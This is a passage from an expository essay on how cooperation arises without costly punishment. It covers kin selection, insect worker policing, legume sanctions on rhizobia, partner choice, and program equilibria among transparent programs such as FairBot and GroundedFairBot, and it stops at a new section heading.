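| Weighted payoffs | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Assortative matching | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The methods differ because weighting holds the partner's action fixed, whereas under matching a relative with the same gene makes the same change. This matters only when the effect of an action depends on what the partner does. *On the Evolution of Altruistic Ethical Rules for Siblings* (Bergstrom 1993) shows the difference in a stag hunt. Suppose two siblings can catch a stag together, worth 3 to each, or each catch a hare worth 1. If a rare gene for stag hunting appears in a population of hare hunters, half the siblings of its carriers also have it. The carriers therefore average 1.5, more than the hare hunters' 1, and the gene spreads. With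 weighted payoffs, a player whose sibling hunts hares gets 1.5 by hunting hares too and only 0.5 by hunting stags, so hare hunting appears stable.

Matching is the better method for genes that control how both siblings play, since Bergstrom derives it directly from how siblings inherit genes. Marshall finds that weighting gives the right condition when different genes control the helper's and the recipient's behaviour. Weighting is also the right method for agents who deliberately value each other's payoffs.

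Under matching, full siblings are exactly at the threshold when everyone cooperates. Even then, Bergstrom's conditions imply that a gene for defection could spread if it is recessive, meaning that it affects only animals that inherit it from both parents. So full siblings need not cooperate in the standard dilemma under either method.

Biologists have long argued about how general Hamilton's rule is. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) adds terms for effects that the simple rule omits. In the standard dilemma, a cooperator gives up 1 and provides 4 when its partner defects. If these effects added up, two cooperators would each get 1 + 4 − 1 = 4, but they get only 3. With an interaction term of −1 for this difference, van Veelen's formula gives the same thresholds as matching. The simple rule with *b* = 4 and *c* = 1 would wrongly give a threshold of 1/4. One can always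 choose values of *b* and *c* that make the simple rule fit, but Allen points out in *Evolutionary Biology* (2025) that this requires knowing beforehand whether the trait spread.

### When interests overlap

With weighted payoffs and a relatedness above 2/3, a player no longer gains by defecting on a cooperator. Skyrms calls this game Prisoner's Delight. The argument that repeated cooperation needs conditional responses doesn't apply to it, because that argument depends on defection giving a higher payoff in each round. Kin selection therefore shows that agents can cooperate without threats when their interests overlap enough to remove the dilemma, but not what they would do if they could still gain by cheating.

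The helper has fewer offspring of its own, which is a real sacrifice if self-interest means personal survival and reproduction. Under that definition, relatives are a counterexample to the claim that only punishment makes self-interested agents cooperate. But in the broader sense used here, a mother who feeds her child instead of herself may be doing exactly what she wants, and nobody needs to enforce it.

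The same arithmetic applies to agents who care about each other's goals. Suppose the payoff table lists what each player gets for itself, and each values the other's payoff at *w* times its own. Cooperation is dominant if *w* exceeds 2/3, so two friends with a *w* of 3/4 don't need to threaten each other. If the table already includes the friends' concern for each other, that concern can't be counted again, and a prisoner's dilemma in that table is a real conflict. Yudkowsky's humans and paperclip maximiser have a *w* of zero, so they remain in a dilemma.

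Designers can also build such concern into artificial agents. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives each learning agent a "genotype", a string of digits, and adds other agents' payoffs to its reward in proportion to how similar their genotypes are to its own. Two agents that match in three of four digits give each other's payoffs a weight of 3/4, which would be enough to make cooperation dominant with the payoffs used here.

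Partly shared interests can make retaliation less credible. If two full siblings with weighted payoffs play the dilemma repeatedly, grim trigger fails because a sibling who faces permanent defection gets 2.5 a round by cooperating and only 1.5 by defecting. Marshall mentions an earlier result that kin selection can undermine the evolution of retaliation in the repeated game.

But siblings have another possible punishment. After a breach, the offender could cooperate in every later round while the victim defects. Each would be making the best reply to the other, and the offender would get 2.5 a round instead of 4.5. Defecting on a cooperator gains only 0.5, so the punishment deters a breach if the discount factor δ is at least 1/5. Unrelated players need a δ of at least 1/2. Siblings still rely on punishment, but they can cooperate even if they are much less patient.

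### Policing in insect societies

Honeybee workers have conflicting interests, although Hobbes thought that bees needed no coercive power because their common good did not differ from their private good. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so her daughters are related to each other by only about 0.3. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, and a worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's sons or her sisters' sons. But if all the workers laid eggs and none worked, the colony would die.

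In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008), Ratnieks and Wenseleers use Hamilton's rule to calculate how many workers should lay eggs if nobody interferes. Suppose *e* workers lay eggs and *w* work. A worker who switches to laying has a 1/*e* chance of replacing an average male with her own son, but reduces the colony's productivity by 1/*w*. In a large colony where most males are workers' sons, relatedness to a son can be counted as 1 and relatedness to a sister or nephew as *r*, so the gain from switching is (1 − *r*)/*e* and the loss is 2*r*/*w*.

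The two are equal when a share (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*) of the workers lay eggs. A similar calculation gives the share of female larvae that should develop into queens instead of workers.

| Males the queen mates with | Relatedness among workers | Workers predicted to lay | Female larvae predicted to become queens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 14% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 54% | 56% |

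In honeybee colonies with a queen, only 0.01 to 0.1 percent of workers lay eggs. Relatedness alone can't explain this restraint, which also depends on worker policing, in which workers find and eat each other's eggs. When a colony loses its queen, policing stops and the workers raise a last batch of males before the colony dies out. About 40 percent of workers then lay eggs, fairly close to the predicted 54 percent.

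Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared nine wasp species and the honeybee in *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (2006). In colonies with a queen, fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates killed more of the workers' eggs. More workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related, which seemed to contradict Hamilton's rule. In colonies without a queen, fewer workers laid eggs when they were more closely related, as the rule predicts. The likely explanation is that distant relatives police each other more, which hides the effect of relatedness until policing stops.

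Ten species is a small sample, and losing a queen affects more in a colony than just its policing, but evidence from stingless bees supports the same conclusion. In most stingless bees, as in honeybees, queens are larger than workers, and adult workers can prevent larvae from becoming queens by limiting their food. In the genus *Melipona*, queens and workers are the same size and grow in identical closed cells, so workers cannot stop larvae from becoming queens in this way. Up to 20 percent of female larvae become queens, although a colony needs only one or two a year, and the workers kill the surplus.

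Relatedness still explains much of the cooperation. By the calculation above, nearly half of honeybee workers would not lay eggs even without policing. Ratnieks and Wenseleers think insect societies would still function without it, though less efficiently, and they find little evidence that coercion had a significant role in the origin of these societies.

Relatedness also helps explain why workers police. On the usual scale, where a son counts as 0.5, a honeybee worker is related by 0.25 to the queen's sons and 0.375 to a full sister's sons, but by only 0.15 to an average worker's sons. A worker who eats another worker's egg therefore makes room for a closer relative. This avoids the second-order problem and fits Gardner and West's argument that punishers must benefit more than others do. Across 90 species of ants, bees and wasps, workers' sons made up 0.14 percent of adult males where workers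 were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14 percent where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. Relatedness is not the whole explanation, because policing also occurs in some species whose queens mate only once.

Egg-eating is a punishment in the sense used here, since it lowers the layer's payoff in response to her laying. It is mild because it mostly cancels what she would have gained. It isn't a threat by the counterfactual baseline, since a honeybee worker benefits from eating the egg even if this deters nobody. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) call the result "acquiescence": workers evolve not to lay because laying no longer benefits them. Limiting a larva's food is not even a punishment, because it removes an option before the larva has done anything.

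### Sanctions between species

Relatedness can't align the interests of members of different species. Peas and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in small root growths called nodules. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with carbon. Converting nitrogen takes a lot of energy, so a strain that did less of it could take the plant's carbon and give little in return.

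Peas can't avoid such strains in advance, because nodules form before the bacteria start to provide nitrogen. Instead, the plants give less carbon to nodules that perform poorly. Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, infected peas with two strains, one about half as effective as the other. After 28 days, the less effective strain's nodules were smaller, even when the researchers split each plant's roots between two pots and put one strain in each. The plant must therefore compare nodules across its whole root system.

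The same mediocre strain can escape sanctions if the other nodules are worse. As it occupied more of a plant's nodules, those nodules also grew larger, nearly reaching the size of the better strain's. A plant that cut off most of its nodules would endanger its own nitrogen supply, so it has less to gain from sanctions when it has few good alternatives. *Managing Friends and Foes* reports a similar effect. Nodules with nitrogen-fixing bacteria were 21 percent larger than those with non-fixing bacteria when each plant had only one strain, and about twice as large when plants had both.

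A legume that reduces the carbon supply to its bacteria is withholding cooperation, which saves the plant resources. Some legumes may also punish the bacteria. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) studied a relative of alfalfa with bacteria that could not fix nitrogen. They also grew plants with normal bacteria in air whose nitrogen they had replaced with argon. The plants sanctioned the normal bacteria too, so they were responding to the missing nitrogen and not to the strain. Sanctioned nodules had less of the proteins that support the partnership and showed signs of an active defence against the bacteria. This defence could be costly punishment, but only if it costs the plant something and leaves the bacteria worse off than they would be without a host.

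Under a plant's sanctions, bacterial strains that provide more nitrogen multiply more, and the bacteria don't need to understand or fear anything for this to happen. The sanctions are still a conditional response, and they work between organisms with no shared genetic interest.

### Choosing and leaving partners

Some animals can also choose their partners. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but they can cheat by eating the client's mucus or flesh. According to Ratnieks and Wenseleers, clients respond by avoiding cleaners they have seen cheating, switching to other cleaners, or chasing the cheater, which then cheats less. Only chasing requires the client to spend effort harming the cleaner.

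In the 1990s, the biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein proposed that animals that can choose among several partners take part in biological markets. Those that offer more attract better partners, and how much they must offer depends on supply and demand. A cleaner fish with many competitors nearby has to provide better service than one with no rivals, even if the fish it cleans never attack it.

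In 2004, the psychologist Athena Aktipis used computer simulations to study a very simple form of partner choice. Her "walk away" strategy always cooperates but leaves a partner who defects. It did well under a range of conditions, including against strategies that stay and retaliate. Cooperators who follow it stay together, while defectors keep losing partners. Aktipis argues elsewhere that such assortment, in which cooperators meet each other more often than by chance, is important to many explanations of cooperation. It can arise from common descent, as it does among relatives, or from agents leaving partners who defect.

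Being able to leave a defector deters defection only if the defector would have trouble finding another cooperative partner. Suppose that a share *s* of the available partners cooperate at first, and that a defector gets a new partner every round. With the standard payoffs, the defector averages 5*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 + 4*s*, per round, compared with 3 for a player in a lasting cooperative pair. Defecting is therefore less profitable only if *s* is below 1/2. Even without reputations, *s* can fall that low, because cooperators who find each other stop searching, which may leave mostly defectors available. But cooperators who are still searching then also do badly, because they get 0 each time they meet a defector.

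People also behave more generously when others can choose them as partners. In a 2007 experiment by Pat Barclay and Robb Willer, participants played a cooperative game, and then an observer played with one of them. Participants gave more when the observer could choose a partner than when the observer only knew what they had given. Observers tended to choose the more generous player, so participants had a reason to outdo each other.

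Whether leaving counts as punishment depends on why the agent leaves and what happens to its partner. Leaving a partner because it defected is punishment, in the form of withheld cooperation, if the partner ends up worse off. If the partner immediately finds an equally good replacement, leaving doesn't lower its payoff and so isn't punishment. An agent that leaves a partner who has done nothing wrong for a better offer isn't punishing it either, even though the partner may lose just as much.

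Walking away usually isn't a threat by the counterfactual baseline. An agent with an unreliable partner and a better one available would leave even if doing so influenced nobody, so telling the partner beforehand is only a warning. The announcement becomes a threat if the agent would rather stay but, to get better treatment, says it will leave. Whether the partner should believe this depends partly on the agent's outside option, which also matters in bargaining.

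Partner choice is good evidence against the claim that cooperation requires costly punishment, because agents can protect themselves from cheats by dealing with someone else. But it supports the claim that cooperation requires conditional responses. A cooperator who never left a defector would get 0 in every round, and the defector would have no reason to change.

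## Cooperation through mutual inspection of source code

An agent that stops dealing with a cheat has usually been cheated once already. Agents that can read each other's decision procedures before they act might avoid even that first loss, even if they share no interests and will never meet again. The LessWrong commenter who defended this idea wrote that it has nothing to do with crime and punishment. Computer programs allow a fairly clean test of that view, because a program's code determines what it would do if the other program were different.

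In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's code as input and outputs an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs as in the original game. The programs act once, at the same time. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

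### Cooperating with an exact copy

R. P. McAfee described the simplest cooperative program in 1984, and J. V. Howard described it again in 1988. Tennenholtz rediscovered it in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which gave the equilibrium its name. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot.

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if the opponent's code is identical to mine: cooperate
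    otherwise: defect
```

If both players submit CliqueBot in the standard prisoner's dilemma, each gets 3. CliqueBot defects against any other program, which would leave a player who switched with at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. This works because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, an idea Tennenholtz credits to John von Neumann.

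CliqueBot is fragile. An extra space or a comment in one copy makes two CliqueBots defect on each other. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact text, but Oesterheld points out on the podcast AXRP that people often write programs separately and at different times. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to choose them in advance.

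### Cooperating on a proof

A more flexible program could work out whether its opponent will cooperate. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues study, looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will.

```
FairBot(opponent):
    search for a proof that the opponent cooperates with me
    if there is one: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. Critch reports that he has seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict this outcome, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first. They expected both programs to search for a proof, fail to find one, and defect.

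The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It applies to formal systems that can express ordinary arithmetic and so can make statements about their own proofs. According to the theorem, if such a system can prove "if *p* has a proof, then *p* is true", then it can prove *p* itself. This is surprising because one might expect a sound system to be able to prove that sentence for every *p*, including false ones. The theorem can be proved as follows:

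1. Construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* has a proof, then *p*". Arithmetic allows self-referring sentences of this kind.
2. Suppose *L* has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *L* has one. Together with *L*, this yields a proof of *p*. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *L* has a proof, then *p* has a proof".
3. By assumption, the system proves "if *p* has a proof, then *p*". It therefore proves "if *L* has a proof, then *p*".
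4. That sentence is equivalent to *L*, so the system has now proved *L*. It can also prove that *L* has a proof, and with step 3 this gives *p*.

Now take two FairBots, possibly written by different people. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first program cooperates if *B* has a proof, so the system proves "if *B* has a proof, then *A*". For the same reason, it proves "if *A* has a proof, then *B*".
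2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" contains a proof of each. The system therefore proves "if '*A* and *B*' has a proof, then *A* and *B*".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "*A* and *B*".
4. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

Mutual defection would also have been consistent, but FairBot's code acts only on proofs of cooperation, not on proofs of defection.

The argument as given assumes an unlimited proof search. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and showed that two programs of this type still cooperate if their limits are high enough. Two FairBots form a program equilibrium, because an opponent can get 3, 1 or 0 against FairBot but never 5. They also don't need to use the same programming language or even exactly the same axioms. The main difficulty is practical, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about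 a program as opaque as a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

### Cooperating on a simulation

A program could also run its opponent's code and copy the result, instead of proving what the opponent will do. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever acts. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this problem by giving each program a small chance of cooperating immediately instead of simulating.

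```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: simulate the opponent playing against me, and copy its action
```

When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates without simulating its opponent. The program that was simulating it copies that move, as does each earlier program in the chain, so both original programs cooperate with certainty. With an ε of 0.1, each program starts a chain of nine simulations on average.

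Suppose that the opponent instead defects with probability *q*. GroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)*q*. With the standard payoffs, the opponent expects

3 − (1 − 3ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*².

If ε is at most 1/3, this is highest when *q* is zero, so no amount of defection helps. Two copies are therefore in equilibrium, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) also states. The table shows expected payoffs when ε is 0.1.

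| Opponent | Chance that GroundedFairBot cooperates | GroundedFairBot's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another GroundedFairBot | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Always cooperates | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Defects 5% of the time | 95.5% | 2.94 | 2.96 |
| Defects half the time | 55% | 2.18 | 2.43 |
| Always defects | 10% | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. The probability of a further simulation, 1 − ε, plays the same role as the discount factor δ in a repeated game. It must be at least 2/3 to deter defection, the same minimum as for δ under tit-for-tat.

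GroundedFairBot also responds to a small lapse with a small penalty, whereas CliqueBot would treat an opponent that defects 5 percent of the time just like one that always defects. On AXRP, Oesterheld says it is unclear how harshly a program should respond to slightly imperfect cooperation, and that nobody has formalized the intuitive idea of a robust equilibrium as a solution concept.

### The folk theorem for programs

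Tennenholtz generalised the exact-copy idea to any game with any number of players. Suppose the players want a particular outcome, which may involve each of them randomising independently. They all submit this program:

```
AgreementBot(all other programs):
    if player j's code differs from mine:
        play my part in holding player j to its minimax payoff
    otherwise: play my part in the agreed outcome
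```

If everyone submits AgreementBot, the comparison succeeds and the programs carry out the agreement. If player *j* submits something else, all the other programs detect the difference and switch to the actions that hold *j* to its minimax payoff, which is by definition the most *j* can then get. So when the agreement gives every player at least its minimax payoff, nobody gains by deviating, and the agreement is a program equilibrium.

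The converse is also easy to prove for two players. A player can always submit a program that ignores the other's code and plays the mix of actions that guarantees the player its minimax payoff, so no equilibrium can give the player less. In the prisoner's dilemma, that program defects and gets at least 1.

Tennenholtz describes his result in terms of punishment rather than as an alternative to it. He calls the minimax payoff the "threat point" and writes that a deviation will "cause the deviator to be punished". He also observes that programs implement the ideas behind the repeated-game folk theorems in a one-shot game.

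In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can punish the other player only by defecting. If the players can also burn each other's barns, the theorem allows coercive outcomes. For example, they could submit programs under which player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates, and each program burns the other player's barn if the two programs don't match. Player 1 gets 5, the highest payoff in the game. Player 2 gets 0 and would get −2 by submitting anything else. This is an equilibrium, although player 2 does worse than under mutual defection. It depends on a coercive threat, which works because the programs can inspect each other's code.

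The hundred prisoners with dials can get stuck in the same way even if they play only once. If all their programs choose 99 when the codes match and 100 when they don't, a prisoner who instead submits a program that always chooses 30 raises the temperature from 99 to 99.3.

### Committing voluntarily

Tennenholtz's players have to let a program decide for them. In *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), each player can also decline to commit and play the original game. Players who commit choose a device, such as a lawyer, a contract or an advertisement, which selects an action for them.

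Each device responds to the other player's device, not to the action that device selects. This avoids circular commitments, such as two shops each advertising that they charge $500 but will undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements, since each price would have to be lower than the other.

One example is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse who has no lawyer. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium.

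Kalai and colleagues also reach some outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover. Consider this game, in which the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The players would do best to let a coin decide who relinquishes, which gives each an expected payoff of 5. If they randomise independently, they sometimes both fight or both relinquish, and the most they can each expect is 3⅛. They need a random draw that determines both actions and that neither can rig.

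In Kalai and colleagues' device, each player submits a proposed agreement, a fallback action, and a number between 0 and 1. If the proposals match, the device adds the two numbers, drops any whole part, and uses the result to draw an outcome. If one player picks a number at random, the result is random whatever number the other submits, so neither player can bias the draw. If the proposals differ, or if one player declines to commit, both players take their fallback actions.

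In equilibrium, each player chooses a fallback that holds the other to its minimax payoff. With two players, this can support any outcome that gives both at least their minimax payoffs, including outcomes that need a joint lottery. In the game above, the fallback is to fight, which each player would do anyway without an agreement. But in a game with barn-burning, the fallback could be to burn the other's barn. Commitment is voluntary, but refusing to commit doesn't protect a player from the other's commitment.

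The theorem also does not determine which agreement the players will choose. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office full of possible contracts, where a contract takes effect only if buyer and seller both sign it. The two are much more likely to sign the same one if they talk beforehand.

### What simulation can sustain

GroundedFairBot doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program simulated both of the others whenever it didn't cooperate immediately, the simulations would multiply faster than they ended. With an ε of 0.1, the chance that the process ever stopped would be at most one in nine.

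Cooper and colleagues avoid this with a sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs in the earlier rounds, by giving them the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed, and responds to what they did. The count shrinks with each level of simulation, so the process ends. The programs can also identify who defected first, which matters when a punishment has to target one player.

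If all programs read the same random sequence, they can sustain every outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff. They do this by simulating a repeated game and punishing deviations within it, as in the folk theorem for repeated games.

Without a shared sequence, the programs can sustain fewer outcomes. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates and 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, they can enforce a fair split, which leaves everyone with 9 after the fees, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector. If the other two defect instead, pirate 1 can still take 14.

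Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. Each of the other two pirates independently detects this in its own simulations with probability at most 3/4, so both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. When both do, pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise it expects (3/4 × 14) + (1/4 × 10) = 13. Its overall expectation is therefore at least 10.75, more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. If the others respond by defecting, it still expects about 10.66.

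Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that rely only on simulation can't sustain full cooperation among these pirates, under the mild condition that no program refuses to halt as a punishment. Exact copies of AgreementBot could sustain it, because each would always detect a different program. Simulating behaviour tolerates harmless differences between programs better than comparing text does, but it makes coordinated punishment less reliable. In games where each action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff regardless of what the others do, such as the donation game from the previous section, however, simulation can sustain every outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff, even without shared randomness.

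A second example resembles Hobbes's problem of who performs first. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. Player 2's program always returns the $4. Player 1's program simulates player 2's program twice and sends the money only if that program returns the $4 both times.

If player 2 switched to a program that kept the money with probability *q*, its expected payoff would be (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is never more than the $2 it gets by being fair. With only one simulation, its expected payoff would be (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*), and it could get $2.25 by keeping the money a quarter of the time. The only sanction in this equilibrium is that player 1 keeps its own $3. Player 2's program needs no conditions, because player 2 cannot be cheated once it has the money.

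### Deleting the defecting branch

Cooperation between transparent programs depends at least partly on punishment, because it breaks down when the part of the code that defects is removed. Without that branch, CliqueBot, FairBot and GroundedFairBot all become CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. The best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, which always defects and gets 5 while CooperateBot gets 0.

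By the same reasoning, in every equilibrium where two programs are certain to cooperate with each other, each would defect against DefectBot at least half the time. Suppose one of them would cooperate with DefectBot with probability *c*. The other player could switch to DefectBot and expect a payoff of 1 + 4*c*. In equilibrium this cannot exceed 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, so *c* is at most 1/2.

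A gentler change would keep the defecting branch but make cooperation the default. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", does this by defecting only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

```
CupodBot(opponent):
    search for a proof that the opponent defects against me
    if there is one: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled an open question in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* by showing that when CupodBot meets FairBot, CupodBot cooperates and FairBot defects. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CupodBot. The proof system treats the two actions symmetrically, so the same exchange turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs therefore take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never cooperates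 with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

The table applies the standard payoffs to the outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues proved for searches with a high enough limit. Each cell shows the payoff to the program on the left.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
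| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **CupodBot** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

CupodBot defects against DefectBot, whose behaviour is easy to prove. But FairBot defects against CupodBot because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and CupodBot can't prove this within its own search limit, so CupodBot cooperates. Two CupodBots defect against each other, because the argument that makes FairBots cooperate, when applied to defection, gives each a proof that the other will defect. Being able to punish defection is therefore not enough to sustain cooperation. FairBot's cooperation is stable because it defects unless it has evidence that the other agent will cooperate.

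Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against CooperateBot and takes the payoff of 5. An unconditional cooperator can therefore be exploited even by programs that cooperate with each other.

Unconditional cooperators can still do well when other programs deter defection. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Either all or about 96 percent of the populations ended in full cooperation, depending on the answer to an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. In most of these populations, CooperateBot survived alongside FairBot. But in every fully cooperative equilibrium among the eight programs, both players submitted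 FairBot with probability at least 1/9.

The deletion test is evidence that cooperation requires conditional responses but not costly punishment. Like tit-for-tat, FairBot offers a conditional benefit and makes no threat, judged by the counterfactual baseline. The LessWrong commenter was right that cooperation need not involve a crime or harsh penalty, but it still depends on what the program would do to a defector.

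### What inspection makes unnecessary

Players who can inspect each other's programs can cooperate even if they will never meet again. In a repeated game, a defector gets one good round before the punishment starts, so only patient players can cooperate. CliqueBot and FairBot respond to a defection in the same round, so a defector never gets the 5 for exploiting a cooperator, and even completely impatient players can cooperate.

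Inspection also makes commitments credible, because a submitted program runs as written even if its owner would by then prefer something else. This applies to harsh threats too. A threat to burn a barn at a loss would normally be empty when the game is about to end, but a program can carry it out.

Finally, the punishment need never happen. If both players submit the programs that the equilibrium calls for, neither program defects. Punishment also never happens in repeated games without mistakes, but a player in those games can only test whether a threat is real by defecting and risking punishment. With access to source code, a player can check by reading or simulating the other program. Fragile programs are the exception. Two CliqueBots whose code differs by one space will punish each other, even though neither player tried to cheat.

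### When a program can hide what it will do

These advantages depend on how much each program learns about the other. Duclaux and colleagues study partial transparency, in which a program receives only a signal about its opponent's code. In their terms, a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that produces the same signal but takes whatever action the player wants.

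If both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomises over programs, the only possible outcomes of program equilibria are the ordinary game's pure Nash equilibria, in which nobody randomises. Suppose that two programs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Player 1 could switch to a program that defects but gives player 2's program the same signal. Player 2's program would still cooperate, so player 1 would get 5 instead of 3. The original programs were therefore not in equilibrium. In general, each player's action must be a best reply to the other's, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, players can sustain any pure Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game with programs that ignore their signals.

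Inspection can reveal a lot and still fail in this way. Suppose a player can test the other's program on sample opponents. A program that passes every test but defects in the real game is an undetectable deviation, unless the real game looks just like a test. On AXRP, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

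Duclaux and colleagues measured how much information their eight programs needed to cooperate. They varied the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed, from 0 (no transparency) to 1 (full transparency). A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with under full transparency. Duclaux and colleagues call the required probability the program's caution.

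With a caution of 0.5, full cooperation became an equilibrium once a signal of how similarly programs behaved removed 14 percent of the uncertainty. For a signal of how similar their code was, 7 percent was enough. With a caution of 0.8, the behavioural signal had to remove 48 percent. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact figures depend on the choice of programs and, like the population results, on the question about proof lengths.

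Economists have reached different conclusions about commitments that the other side can't see. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1985 paper by Katz and Shapiro, who argued that secretly hiring an agent cannot really change the equilibrium of a game. In 1993, Fershtman and Kalai argued that hiring an agent secretly can greatly change the payoffs if we consider only perfect equilibria, which exclude threats that aren't credible.

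### Promised payments

Players might also commit to rewarding each other. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can make a binding promise to pay the other for cooperating. With the standard payoffs, suppose each promises 2.5. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 3. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 and the cooperator gets 0 + 2.5 = 2.5. If both defect, each gets 1. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does.

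But players may prefer to promise something else. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that promised payments can lower everyone's total payoff. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with an example of two drivers heading towards each other.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

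The players' combined payoff is highest, at 3, when only player 1 swerves. Before the game, player 1 promises player 2 a payment of 20 if that happens. Swerving while player 2 goes straight would then leave player 1 with −19, which is worse than a crash, so player 1 will go straight whatever player 2 does. Player 2 therefore has to swerve, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 0, and player 1 never pays anything. The promise works like the bet that Schelling's house buyer makes to force down the price.

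Geffner and colleagues prevent such manoeuvres by having the players make only small promises in each of many rounds. The process continues only while everyone agrees. After each round, the game must still have a "punishment equilibrium", a Nash equilibrium that gives every player less than the planned outcome. If anyone departs from the plan, the others end the process and play that equilibrium. Because each round's promises are small, a player who deviates can't eliminate the punishment equilibrium before the others use it.

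In one example, two players get 0 each in the only equilibrium, (A, A). Another outcome, (B, B), gives player 1 a payoff of 10 and player 2 a payoff of −3. In each of six rounds, player 1 promises one unit to be paid if they play (B, B), which brings the payoffs to 4 and 3. If player 1 stops early or promises something else, both go back to (A, A). Apart from a few degenerate cases, players can use this method to reach any outcome with the highest possible total payoff, provided that everyone prefers it to some equilibrium of the original game. The payments are rewards, but the players keep making them because they would otherwise return to an equilibrium that they all like less. In the example, returning to (A, A) only withholds cooperation, since the players would have played it without any promises.

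## Cooperation from similar reasoning or a cooperative disposition

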